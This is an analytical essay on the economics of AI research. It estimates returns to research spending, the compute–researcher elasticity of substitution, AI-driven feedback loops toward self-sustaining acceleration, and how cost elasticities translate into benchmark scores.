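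A more basic problem with using this α for a modern AI laboratory is that it describes research in general, where pay is the main expense. In Cunningham and colleagues' figures for AI, pay is only about a third of the cost. The same reasoning then gives an α of about 0.67, so doubling compute would raise output by 59 percent rather than 15 percent. Douglas and Verstyuk's conclusion that people underrate the importance of researchers may have been true for most of the period they studied, but it is a weak basis for dividing a budget between researchers and compute in 2026.

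The equation also has no counterpart to β. It makes the current state of the art depend on current inputs, which implies that chess programs would get worse if researchers stopped working. Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge this problem in a footnote. The equation works better for papers and patents, which researchers have to produce anew each year, than for benchmark records, which persist without further research.

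### When AI systems do some of the research

AI systems now write much of the code at the laboratories that build them, so more capable AI is an input to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues extend the Jones model to include a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and these systems add to research effort, which leads to still better algorithms.

They want to know when the loop becomes strong enough for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. This happens if three elasticities multiply to more than 1:

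(return to research) × (elasticity of research effort with respect to capability) × (elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

To see why, suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by one percent. If this leads to a further rise of more than one percent, each round of the feedback loop is bigger than the last and progress accelerates. If it leads to a further rise of half a percent, the next rise is a quarter of a percent, and the effect dies away.

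For the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues use 1, since they take both efficiency and effort to triple every year. For the last elasticity they use the ECI's slope of 6.5 against log compute, and assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. They have almost no evidence on the middle elasticity, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154

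Acceleration becomes self-sustaining if one more ECI point makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in a model's capability score has made engineers about 9 percent more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading that fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln 4 / 16, or 0.087 per point. The three elasticities then multiply to 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, a little over half of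 what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

The 9 percent figure is probably too high. The engineers were rating themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. Engineers are also only one input to research. If they make up a third of research effort and the rest stays the same, making them four times as productive raises effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or 1.6, which is about 3 percent per point.

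However, the 9 percent gain per point is an average over more than a year, and the gain is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine of the 16 points, the current gain per point would already be at the threshold. They also cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

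The middle elasticity can also be estimated without asking engineers about themselves. A laboratory can get more AI labour from a better model or from running more copies of the one it has. Cunningham and colleagues calculate from older work that one ECI point is worth about 16 to 35 percent more computation for running AI systems. Under their assumptions, the middle elasticity equals the logarithm of that gain (0.15 to 0.3) multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running the systems. For the elasticity to reach 0.154, a laboratory would have to spend half its research budget on running AI systems at the higher value, or slightly more than its whole budget at the lower one. The actual share was probably far smaller over most of the period these estimates cover, though it is rising quickly.

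The result also depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, which is disputed. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 0.074, below the estimate of 0.087. If it grows 1.5-fold, the threshold is 0.42, far above the estimate. So the same model and survey answers can put AI research on either side of self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough and say that the model itself could be wrong, which seems fair.

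Their other caveats mostly concern whether the elasticities would stay constant. AI agents may run out of easy improvements. In a METR experiment, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found savings cheaply at first, but progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors could continue at about $2,500 for each further one percent saved. The loop could also weaken if experimental compute or good data is scarce, if algorithms work only in larger training runs, or if AI systems get better at narrow optimisation and little else. Public opposition might also slow development. In early 2026, it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in three months. More capable AI could strengthen the loop by earning more revenue, which pays for more compute, but the calibration ignores this effect because it works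 more slowly.

Even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself would increase what a research budget achieves. If the three elasticities multiply to m, each gain in algorithmic efficiency leads to further gains of m times the original, then m² times, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − m) times the original gain. At Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.56, the feedback multiplies the long-run return to research by 2.3. If the gain per ECI point is 3 percent instead of 9, the feedback raises the return by only about a quarter.

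## Whether extra money buys progress

In the economic models, a laboratory can buy research effort, and in the surveys, experts imagine somebody buying it. But a laboratory that doubles its budget gets twice the research effort only if it can buy twice as much of everything at the same prices. If chips are scarce, for instance, it may have to spend the money on people instead, and the gain then depends on how well extra people make up for the missing chips.

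### Ten times the researchers

Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It appears in the constant-elasticity formula for research effort R,

R = [γ × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where E is experimental compute, L is the number of researchers and γ is the weight on compute. Doubling both inputs doubles R whatever the value of σ. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either one limits what the other can do. At exactly 1, the formula turns into the Cobb–Douglas function that Douglas and Verstyuk used.

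Suppose a laboratory hires ten times as many researchers but gets no more chips. Let E and L both start at 1, and let γ be 2/3, roughly compute's share of research spending. If substitution is easy, with σ at 2, then

R = (2/3 + 1/3 × √10)² ≈ 2.96

and if it is poor, with σ at 0.5, then

R = 1 / (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/10) ≈ 1.43

So the same hiring nearly triples research effort in one case and raises it by 43 percent in the other.

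| Researchers, with compute fixed | Effort if σ = 2 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| 10 times as many | 2.96 | 2.15 | 1.43 |
| 100 times as many | 16.0 | 4.64 | 1.49 |

With σ at 0.5, effort can never exceed 1.5 times its starting level. The value of σ hardly matters if staff only doubles, but it does matter when one input grows far more than the other, as would happen if AI systems supplied a vast amount of new research labour.

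Knowing that compute and labour are complements doesn't tell us much about how tightly compute limits progress. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers speeds up software progress about 30-fold. Equal weights on compute and labour reproduce that figure, and with the same weights a σ of 0.5 would limit the speed-up to twofold.

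### The same records, opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the purchases of four laboratories: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When compute becomes cheaper relative to pay, a laboratory that can easily replace people with compute will buy much more compute per researcher. If laboratories keep their costs as low as possible, the formula implies

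ln(E/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is pay and r is the price of a unit of compute. The slope of this line is σ. From 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024, Whitfill and Wu estimate it at 2.58, so compute and researchers look like strong substitutes.

They then try another version of the formula. Researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current models, and those need more compute as the models grow. The number of such experiments a laboratory can run is proportional to its experimental compute divided by its training compute. When they use this number instead of raw compute, they estimate σ at −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. In the example above, hiring ten times as many researchers would multiply effort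 by 3.2 if σ were 2.58, and leave it unchanged if σ were zero.

Both estimates rely on the fact that laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute. One uses the price of raw compute, which fell steeply relative to wages, so the growing share implies that laboratories were using compute to replace other things. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages, so laboratories probably couldn't do without these experiments.

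The data are better for raw compute than for near-frontier experiments. However, Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ, but it reverses the conclusion. The ratio of raw compute to researchers has also changed enormously, which is evidence against *poor* substitution between them. If they were strong complements, extra compute should by now be almost worthless, yet laboratories keep paying for it. This argument is weaker against the version with near-frontier experiments, because the number of those experiments has probably changed much less.

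The weakest data are on experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. Because the ratio is fixed, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they accept that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. If the true ratio were constant, getting its value wrong would do no harm, since it would only shift the constant in the regression. Their headcounts also include operations and product staff, and they filled gaps in the pay data from job adverts and salary websites.

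Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar across all their checks. That is fair for near-frontier experiments, where σ never rises much above zero, but it seems to overstate the similarity for raw compute. There, the estimate of σ is 1.49 (standard error 0.67) with data from 2020 onwards, and 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices, which would make the inputs mild complements.

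Both of them also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls their findings inconclusive. The two versions differ on whether researchers need more experimental compute as training runs grow, and Cunningham and colleagues say this is still unclear. Later modellers haven't resolved it either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu on the possible bottleneck but leaves experimental compute out of its model.

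Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, think the problem is more fundamental than the value of one parameter. As with chess programs, it is unclear whose effort to count. Language models use "residual connections", which came largely from computer vision, and a count of language researchers would leave out the people who developed them. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than company staff and compute, so including them would raise the estimated return to research.

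They also doubt the Jones model itself. Jones wrote it for economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, but forecasters now apply it to scenarios where research labour grows by orders of magnitude in a few years. The model has no limit on how much work people can do in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress almost at once. Real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. This objection is strong against forecasts of full automation, but it matters much less to a ministry considering a 50% budget increase.

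### What laboratories spend the money on

Spending records are weaker evidence, but they show what laboratories choose to buy. Epoch AI breaks down the 2025 expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. In this breakdown, R&D compute includes final training runs as well as experiments.

| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
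|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30% (with other costs) | 15% | 23% |
| Other | (included above) | 27% | 15% |

The Anthropic column is the least certain, because Epoch AI derived it from press reports of the company's projections. If we leave out customer service and other costs, compute makes up about 75 percent of combined spending on R&D compute and staff at MiniMax, 72 percent at Z.ai, and at least 59 percent at Anthropic. Ho and Whitfill's range for OpenAI in 2024 is 59 to 75 percent, so a weight of two thirds for compute seems reasonable.

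Most R&D compute at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax goes to experiments and other exploratory work. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final training runs accounted for 12.3 percent of this spending at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, compared with about 10 percent at OpenAI in 2024. They took total spending from company accounts or earlier estimates, then calculated what the released models would have cost to train at market chip prices. Exploratory work probably accounts for a somewhat smaller share of computing operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often between experiments than during a final run.

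A laboratory behind the frontier should need fewer experiments because it can see what worked for others, so its next dollar might buy more progress than the leader's. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and without one family of video models MiniMax's share would also be about 12 percent. Denain and Wu sensibly draw no conclusion from three companies.

If these shares are read as elasticities, one percent more compute adds about two thirds of a percent to research effort, but only near the current mix. The shares are also averages, and a laboratory may divide additional money very differently. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If a laboratory that spends two thirds of its research money on compute triples that spending and doubles its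 staff at constant pay, 80 percent of the extra money goes to compute.

### When prices rise too

Extra money also buys less research if it drives up prices. Cunningham and colleagues show that the log growth of research effort equals the log growth of spending minus the log growth of input prices, with each price weighted by its share of spending.

Take a laboratory that doubles its budget, with a third going to staff and the rest to compute. (The price changes here are invented.) If pay rises 40 percent and compute becomes 20 percent dearer, then

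ln 2 − (1/3 × ln 1.4 + 2/3 × ln 1.2) = 0.693 − 0.234 = 0.459

so effort rises only 1.58-fold. If pay rises by the same amount but compute becomes 30 percent cheaper, effort rises 2.27-fold. Spending overstates the growth of effort in the first case and understates it in the second. Cunningham and colleagues know of no ready-made price index for AI research, because compute prices fall quickly while wages do not.

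Ho and Whitfill measure the growth of OpenAI's compute by its annual spending on compute, and their figures imply a return to research of about 0.96. If the price of compute fell 30 percent a year, the same figures would imply a return of 0.79.

A counterfactual about extra money should count only the price changes that the money causes. A laboratory that doubles its budget alone can outbid its rivals for chips and engineers, and its research effort may grow almost in proportion. If every laboratory doubles its budget while chip factories are already at full capacity, the money spent on chips mostly raises their price until the factories expand. *GATE* treats hiring similarly, assuming that doubling the money adds only 27 percent to research labour. The elasticity for one laboratory can therefore be large while the elasticity for the whole field over the same year is close to zero, so forecasters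 have to specify which one they mean.

### Money follows results

The records have a further problem that better price data would not fix, which is that good results attract money. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Much of the growth came from businesses that use its models to write software and do office work. A company with that revenue can afford far more research. A company with promising results but no revenue can too, because laboratories pay for most of their spending with outside investment, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

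Suppose, as an extreme case, that the laboratories' research spending has no effect. Ideas from universities triple algorithmic efficiency every year, and investors respond each time by tripling the laboratories' budgets. An analyst who divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort would get a return to research of 1, the same value that Cunningham and colleagues use, even though the true return to the laboratories' spending would be zero.

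Checking whether spending or progress rose first gives only limited evidence about whether spending caused the progress. Investors try to put in money before results arrive, so spending can rise ahead of progress that would have happened anyway, which makes its effect look larger than it is. The effect can also look too small if a laboratory that has fallen behind spends heavily to catch up.

Whitfill and Wu worried about a version of this problem. If researchers become more productive at using compute, their pay rises and each of them uses more compute, so it looks as though the laboratory replaced people because they had become expensive. To avoid this bias, they used only the variation in relative prices that is associated with local wages for skilled workers, which one laboratory's research is unlikely to affect. The estimates of σ barely changed, at 2.77 for raw compute and 0.13 for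 near-frontier experiments. This is some reassurance about this source of bias, but it doesn't help in choosing between the two versions.

### Learning of a budget and setting one

Interviewers can ask experts to forecast progress under a larger budget, but experts know that money follows results. An expert told to assume that a laboratory's budget doubles may reasonably infer that its research is going well, and raise the forecast for that reason alone.

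Suppose an expert thinks a laboratory's research over the coming year is equally likely to go well or badly, and that investors will then decide whether to double its budget. She expects the extra money to add 4 points to the laboratory's best benchmark score two years later, whether the research went well or badly.

| | Research goes well | Research goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this | 50% | 50% |
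| Chance that investors then double the budget | 80% | 20% |
| Later score with the old budget | 70 | 50 |
| Later score with twice the budget | 74 | 54 |

If she learns that the budget doubled, the chance that research went well rises to 80 percent, and she expects a score of 0.8 × 74 + 0.2 × 54 = 70. If she learns that it stayed the same, she expects 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54. The 16-point gap implies an elasticity of 0.37. But if somebody doubled the budget regardless of how research was going, her forecast would rise only from 60 to 64, an elasticity of 0.09. Her answers are not mistaken, but an analyst who treats the 16-point gap as the effect of money overstates that effect fourfold.

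The AI Impacts question about a decade with half the funding is open to the same reading, because it doesn't give a reason for the cut. Some respondents may have pictured a decade in which AI had disappointed its backers. The energy surveys are probably less open to this reading. Harvard's experts recommended the public budget themselves, which presents it as a choice rather than as evidence of how well the technology is doing.

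An interviewer who wants a forecast for the case in which budgets *turn out* to double could ask:

> Suppose you learn in January 2028 that Laboratory A spent twice as much on research in 2027 as in 2026. What is the highest score you expect its models to reach on Benchmark B by 31 December 2029?

For the effect of *someone doubling* the budget, the question has to provide a cause that has nothing to do with progress:

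> On 1 January 2027, a foundation draws Laboratory A's name in a lottery and gives it enough money to double its planned research budget for 2027. Nobody expected the gift, and research up to that day has gone as it did in reality. Laboratory A pays market prices for staff and chips, and rivals are free to respond. What is the highest score you expect its models to have reached on Benchmark B by 31 December 2029? What score would you expect if a hospital had won the money instead?

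Experts can be asked two questions about a laboratory's budget. The first is how much progress they would expect if they learned that the budget had grown. The second is how much they would expect if a lottery gave extra money to the laboratory, and how much if the money went to a hospital instead. Using a hospital ensures that no rival laboratory gets the money in the comparison case. The expert should give low, middle and high values each time. An investor watching budgets from outside can use the first question, while a ministry deciding on a grant needs the second. Asking both would show how much of an expert's response to a larger budget reflects what the increase suggests about the laboratory, rather than the effect of the money itself. The second kind of forecast is harder to check because such a lottery is unlikely to take place.

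Interviewers could also ask for the expected score on 31 January 2027, too early for the money to have had much effect. An expert whose scores for that date clearly differ with and without the gift is still treating the budget as a sign of how research has been going.

### Evidence that could settle it

The best natural evidence would be a change in compute unrelated to research. If a factory fire delayed one laboratory's chips by six months but not its rival's, forecasters could compare how fast the two improved their algorithms afterwards. A small difference would suggest that researchers can make up for missing compute. The comparison would still be rough, because the delayed laboratory could rent chips elsewhere or copy its rival's ideas. American restrictions on chip exports to China provide weaker evidence, because officials chose China partly for its progress in AI.

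A halted training programme could help show whether extra money buys progress, if the reason for the halt, such as a legal order, was unrelated to how the research was going. But if a laboratory cancelled only its final training runs and gave those chips to its researchers, the halt might show very little. At OpenAI's 2024 proportions, experimental compute would rise by about 11 percent and research effort by about 7 percent, which would be hard to detect in a few months of results. A halt that also covered experiments, while the researchers kept working, would be far more informative.

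Laboratories could learn more by running experiments on their own research. Like Cunningham and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill suggest assigning compute budgets at random, but they would also test whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, laboratories can make progress without many near-frontier experiments. However, only a few companies have enough compute for the largest tests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making experiments cheaper by varying AI labour instead of human labour.

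Their cheapest proposal is to survey research managers, but only about doubling the number of researchers, which is probably too small a change to reveal σ. The table of hiring examples shows that doubling would raise effort by 30 percent with easy substitution and 20 percent with poor substitution. Few managers could tell those apart. Asking about ten times as many researchers would separate the two cases much better, because effort would rise by 196 percent with easy substitution and 43 percent with poor substitution.

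Better spending data would help with the other gaps. Denain and Wu have relied on stock market filings, and a frontier laboratory has now produced one, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), submitted to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. If spending were split each year between experiments, final runs and staff, economists could replace Whitfill and Wu's fixed ratio with real figures. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track how they use their compute and how much of their research spending goes to capital. They also recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly published as industry totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but hide the differences between laboratories that are needed to estimate σ. Even complete accounts would not show whether the money caused the progress unless they also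 recorded why each budget changed.

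## Whether a cost elasticity can be applied to benchmark scores

Suppose a larger budget leads to better algorithms, and experts can estimate how much better. Under the energy protocol, experts estimate how much training compute a fixed level of performance will need at each of two budgets, and the forecaster calculates a cost elasticity from their answers. But the ministry wanted to know what the best system will score on a benchmark. The forecaster can convert the elasticity into a score with a few lines of arithmetic, though each line relies on an assumption that may be wrong.

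### The case for carrying it over

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed for a given level of capability. That compute is like dollars per kilowatt-hour, because the performance stays fixed while the resources fall. If ten times the research budget cuts the compute by a fifth, the elasticity is about −0.10, the same as for the invented solar expert. The interviewer can use the same budgets, three percentiles and formula.

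The economic models already work this way. A return to research of 1 is a long-run cost elasticity of −1 with respect to research effort. The next step, from cost to capability, treats better algorithms like more compute and uses the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Cunningham and colleagues consider this step the best-measured part of their calibration.

Experts may also find compute savings easier to estimate than benchmark scores. Someone who designs training methods can judge how much compute a new method might save, but may have no idea how hard the benchmarks of 2029 will be. Energy researchers had a similar reason for asking engineers about the price of an inverter instead of the price of electricity.

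This argument supports borrowing the nuclear study's method but not its elasticity of −0.08. That figure describes reactors, and there is no particular reason to expect language models to share it. Cunningham and colleagues' return to research is more than ten times as large.

### From a cheaper model to a higher score

The following example converts a cost elasticity of −0.1 into benchmark scores. It makes four assumptions:

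- The elasticity of −0.1 applies to AI. This is for illustration, and is roughly what the nuclear experts' answers implied.
- One unit of log algorithmic efficiency adds 6.5 ECI points, the same as one unit of log training compute.
- The benchmark's slope is 0.2 per ECI point. This is also for illustration, though ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 is close to it.
- The laboratory's training compute stays the same, so the money improves only the algorithms.

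With ten times the budget, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 10^0.1, or 1.26. The gain in ECI points is

6.5 × ln 1.26 = 6.5 × 0.230 ≈ 1.5

and the gain in the log-odds of success is 0.2 × 1.5, or 0.30. The effect on the score depends on where the score started.

| Score at the old budget | Score at ten times the budget | Elasticity of the score |
|---|---|---|
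| 10% | 13.0% | 0.115 |
| 50% | 57.4% | 0.060 |
| 90% | 92.4% | 0.011 |

The same cost elasticity therefore gives score elasticities that differ by a factor of ten. The reason is easy to see from the logistic curve. For a small change in the budget, the elasticity is

ε(score, budget) = 0.1 × 6.5 × 0.2 × (1 − score) = 0.13 × (1 − score)

so it starts near 0.13 when the score is close to zero and shrinks to nothing as the score approaches 100 percent.

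A stronger cost elasticity widens the spread among the score elasticities. If the cost elasticity were −1, ten times the budget would add 15 ECI points and raise the three scores to 69, 95 and 99.4 percent. The score elasticities would then be 0.84, 0.28 and 0.04.

The slope of 6.5 is also uncertain, since comparisons between Llama models of different sizes gave a slope of about 4.0. With that lower slope, the gain in the original example is 0.9 ECI points, and the score elasticities fall by about 40 percent.

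### Ceilings, units and replaced tasks

Most of the problems in that table arise because benchmark scores can't exceed 100 percent. A laboratory whose model already scores 90 percent can't raise its score by more than a ninth, however much it spends.

A score also has no natural unit, and reporting the share of tasks a model fails instead of the share it solves reverses the result. In the example, the model that started at 90 percent cuts its failures from 10 percent to 7.6, an elasticity of −0.12. The model that started at 10 percent cuts its failures from 90 percent to 87, an elasticity of −0.015. The budget now seems to matter most for the strong model, whereas it seemed to matter most for the weak model when we counted successes. Inverting a cost measure changes only the sign of the elasticity, so dollars per kilowatt-hour and kilowatt-hours per dollar give elasticities of the same size.

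The ECI has no ceiling, but its zero is arbitrary. If ten times the budget raises a score from 150 to 151.5, the rise is 1 percent and the elasticity is 0.004. If Epoch AI had set its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the same improvement would take the index from 50 to 51.5, and the elasticity would be 0.013. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the arbitrary zero by defining capability as e raised to the power of the ECI, which makes the elasticity 0.65. Each figure is correct for its own measure of capability, so we can't interpret a forecaster's elasticity without knowing which measure the forecaster used.

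Finally, evaluators drop a benchmark once most models solve it and adopt a harder one, whereas a kilowatt-hour in 2030 will be the same as one in 2010. If they replace a benchmark on which a laboratory scores 90 percent with one on which it scores 10 percent, the elasticity of its headline score rises tenfold, even though its research is no more productive. The new benchmark may also have a different slope. From a starting score of 50 percent, the gain of 1.5 ECI points gives an elasticity of 0.063 on ARC-AGI and 0.025 on WeirdML.

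Cost outcomes also become less useful over time, though in a different way. A forecast of the compute needed to match GPT-2 is still clear in 2026, but hardly anyone needs a model that weak.

### Gains that depend on scale

The conversion assumes that a better algorithm gives the same multiplier at every model size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that this is wrong for some of the most important inventions. They started from an earlier estimate that language model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to trace the gain to particular changes.

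They first altered one component at a time in a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and measured how much compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from replacing an older design called the LSTM, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold. Asking experts about each component separately and multiplying their answers could therefore overestimate the total gain.

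Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes. To reach an easy target for prediction error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. For a harder target, it needed 29 times as much. They extrapolated this widening gap to the compute that developers typically used for notable models in 2023:

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
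|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the total gain, measured logarithmically. For small models, the estimated gain over the whole period is less than 100-fold.

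If better algorithms help large models more than small ones, a cost elasticity must be stated for a particular scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten times the research budget makes algorithms 1.26 times as efficient for the largest models but only 1.05 times as efficient for models a university can afford. The frontier laboratory would then gain 1.5 ECI points and the university 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues accept that in that case the figure of 6.5 may describe only the effect of more compute, and that better algorithms could have a different effect.

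The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, that all use mixture of experts, which activates only part of the network at a time. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, because the Transformer's advantage increases with compute, but their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays constant at two times. An analyst who chose the LSTM as the baseline would record rapid algorithmic progress, and might credit it to research spending, even though nobody invented anything new during the series.

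The exact multipliers are uncertain. The Transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold estimate extends the fitted lines far beyond that size. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that better tuning of the LSTMs might narrow the gap. They ran no experiments on training data, and the study doesn't cover reasoning models. The gap's widening from 7.9-fold to 29-fold is better evidence because it lies within the range they tested, and it is enough to show that a single multiplier doesn't fit every scale.

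### Cheaper models and more capable ones

Even at one scale, research can make existing abilities cheaper without adding new ones. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger model's answers, is a common example. It can greatly reduce the cost of running a model at a given level of ability, but developers need the larger model first.

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models these two kinds of progress separately. Capability there is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output that a unit of compute produces on those tasks. (The compute in question runs finished models, so this is not the same as algorithmic efficiency, which concerns training.)

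In the standard economic model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It seems similarly doubtful that enough copies of a weak AI system could always replace a strong one.

Tadepalli divides growth in AI efficiency by growth in research staff and gets a return of 1.07, which means that each doubling of cumulative research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. The data come mostly from falling costs, so expert elicitation of the kind used for energy technologies could help estimate this return.

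Estimating the return for capability requires different data, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and the lengths of 96 tasks that METR timed people doing. If the longest tasks follow a standard statistical pattern, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend due to more training compute, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45. With each doubling of research input, the share of work that only people can do falls by a factor of about 2.5.

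The two returns measure different things, so capability doesn't necessarily improve three times as fast as efficiency. Knowing only one return is not enough, because in Tadepalli's model human researchers become the bottleneck if AI gets cheaper but can't do new tasks. If it can do new tasks but gets no cheaper, the same compute has to be spread across more work. An expert who knew exactly how research lowers costs could still be badly wrong about which tasks AI will be able to do.

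The estimates are very uncertain. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. The four estimates behind the efficiency figure range from growth of about 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year.

Tadepalli counts doing the same task better as efficiency and doing a new task as capability. A benchmark score combines the two, so a rise from 50 to 57 percent could mean that the model became more reliable on tasks it could already do, or that it solved some it previously could not.

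### Narrow gains and broad ones

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Computers can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is valid, so AI systems can practise such tasks millions of times. Other work provides much less feedback. Research spending could therefore produce large gains on coding and mathematics benchmarks but much smaller ones in work such as hospital administration.

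In Cunningham and colleagues' model, broad capability responds to algorithmic efficiency, but this response may weaken as algorithms improve. A forecaster who estimated the strength of the response on one set of tasks shouldn't assume the same value for another set, or for the same set later. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for spillovers. For example, a narrow system might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help on almost all tasks.

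Improving only one part of an algorithm can also bring diminishing returns. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. If they cut that stage's compute tenfold, total compute falls to 55 percent of what it was, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. If they cut it a hundredfold, overall efficiency rises 1.98-fold, and no further cut to that stage can more than double it. An elasticity measured over the first tenfold cut would greatly overstate the gain from the next one.

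### Public energy budgets and private AI spending

By You's estimate, Anthropic spent more than twice as much on compute in the third quarter of 2026 as Harvard's high solar budget provided for a whole year. The nuclear study's elasticity shrank as budgets grew, so it would be unwise to extend it to sums the experts never considered.

AI budgets also change much faster. At fourfold growth a year, Anthropic's compute spending rises tenfold in about 20 months. The energy experts mostly estimated costs for 2030, often about two decades away, which left plenty of time for research to produce results. A forecaster who applied their long-run elasticity to a laboratory's next two years would probably overestimate the gains.

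Spillovers are harder to compare. A government usually wants other people to use the research it pays for, while an AI laboratory tries to keep its methods from rivals. But researchers change jobs and publish papers, so some of one laboratory's spending improves its rivals' models. The elasticity of that laboratory's own score leaves out those gains. The energy studies didn't fully settle how public and private money interact either. Verdolini and colleagues explain that researchers have to choose which conditions to state and which to leave to the experts' judgement, because every stated condition means more questions.

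A more basic difference is that energy research budgets pay for finding better designs, and sometimes for demonstration plants, but not for building the power stations. An AI laboratory's research budget usually also covers the training run. The worked example held training compute fixed. If the laboratory also used ten times as much compute, the ECI would rise by another 15 points. A forecast based on the cost elasticity alone would include only the 1.5 points from better algorithms, which is 9 percent of the total gain.

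### The price of a fixed score

AI does have cost outcomes in dollars. The price of a benchmark score is the company's published price per unit of text multiplied by the amount of text the model reads and writes during the benchmark. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated this in *The Price of Progress* for models between April 2024 and November 2025. They estimated how fast the price of a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and performance.

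| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price for a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The interval for software engineering includes a rise in price, so that result provides very little information. For science and mathematics, the price falls fast and fairly clearly.

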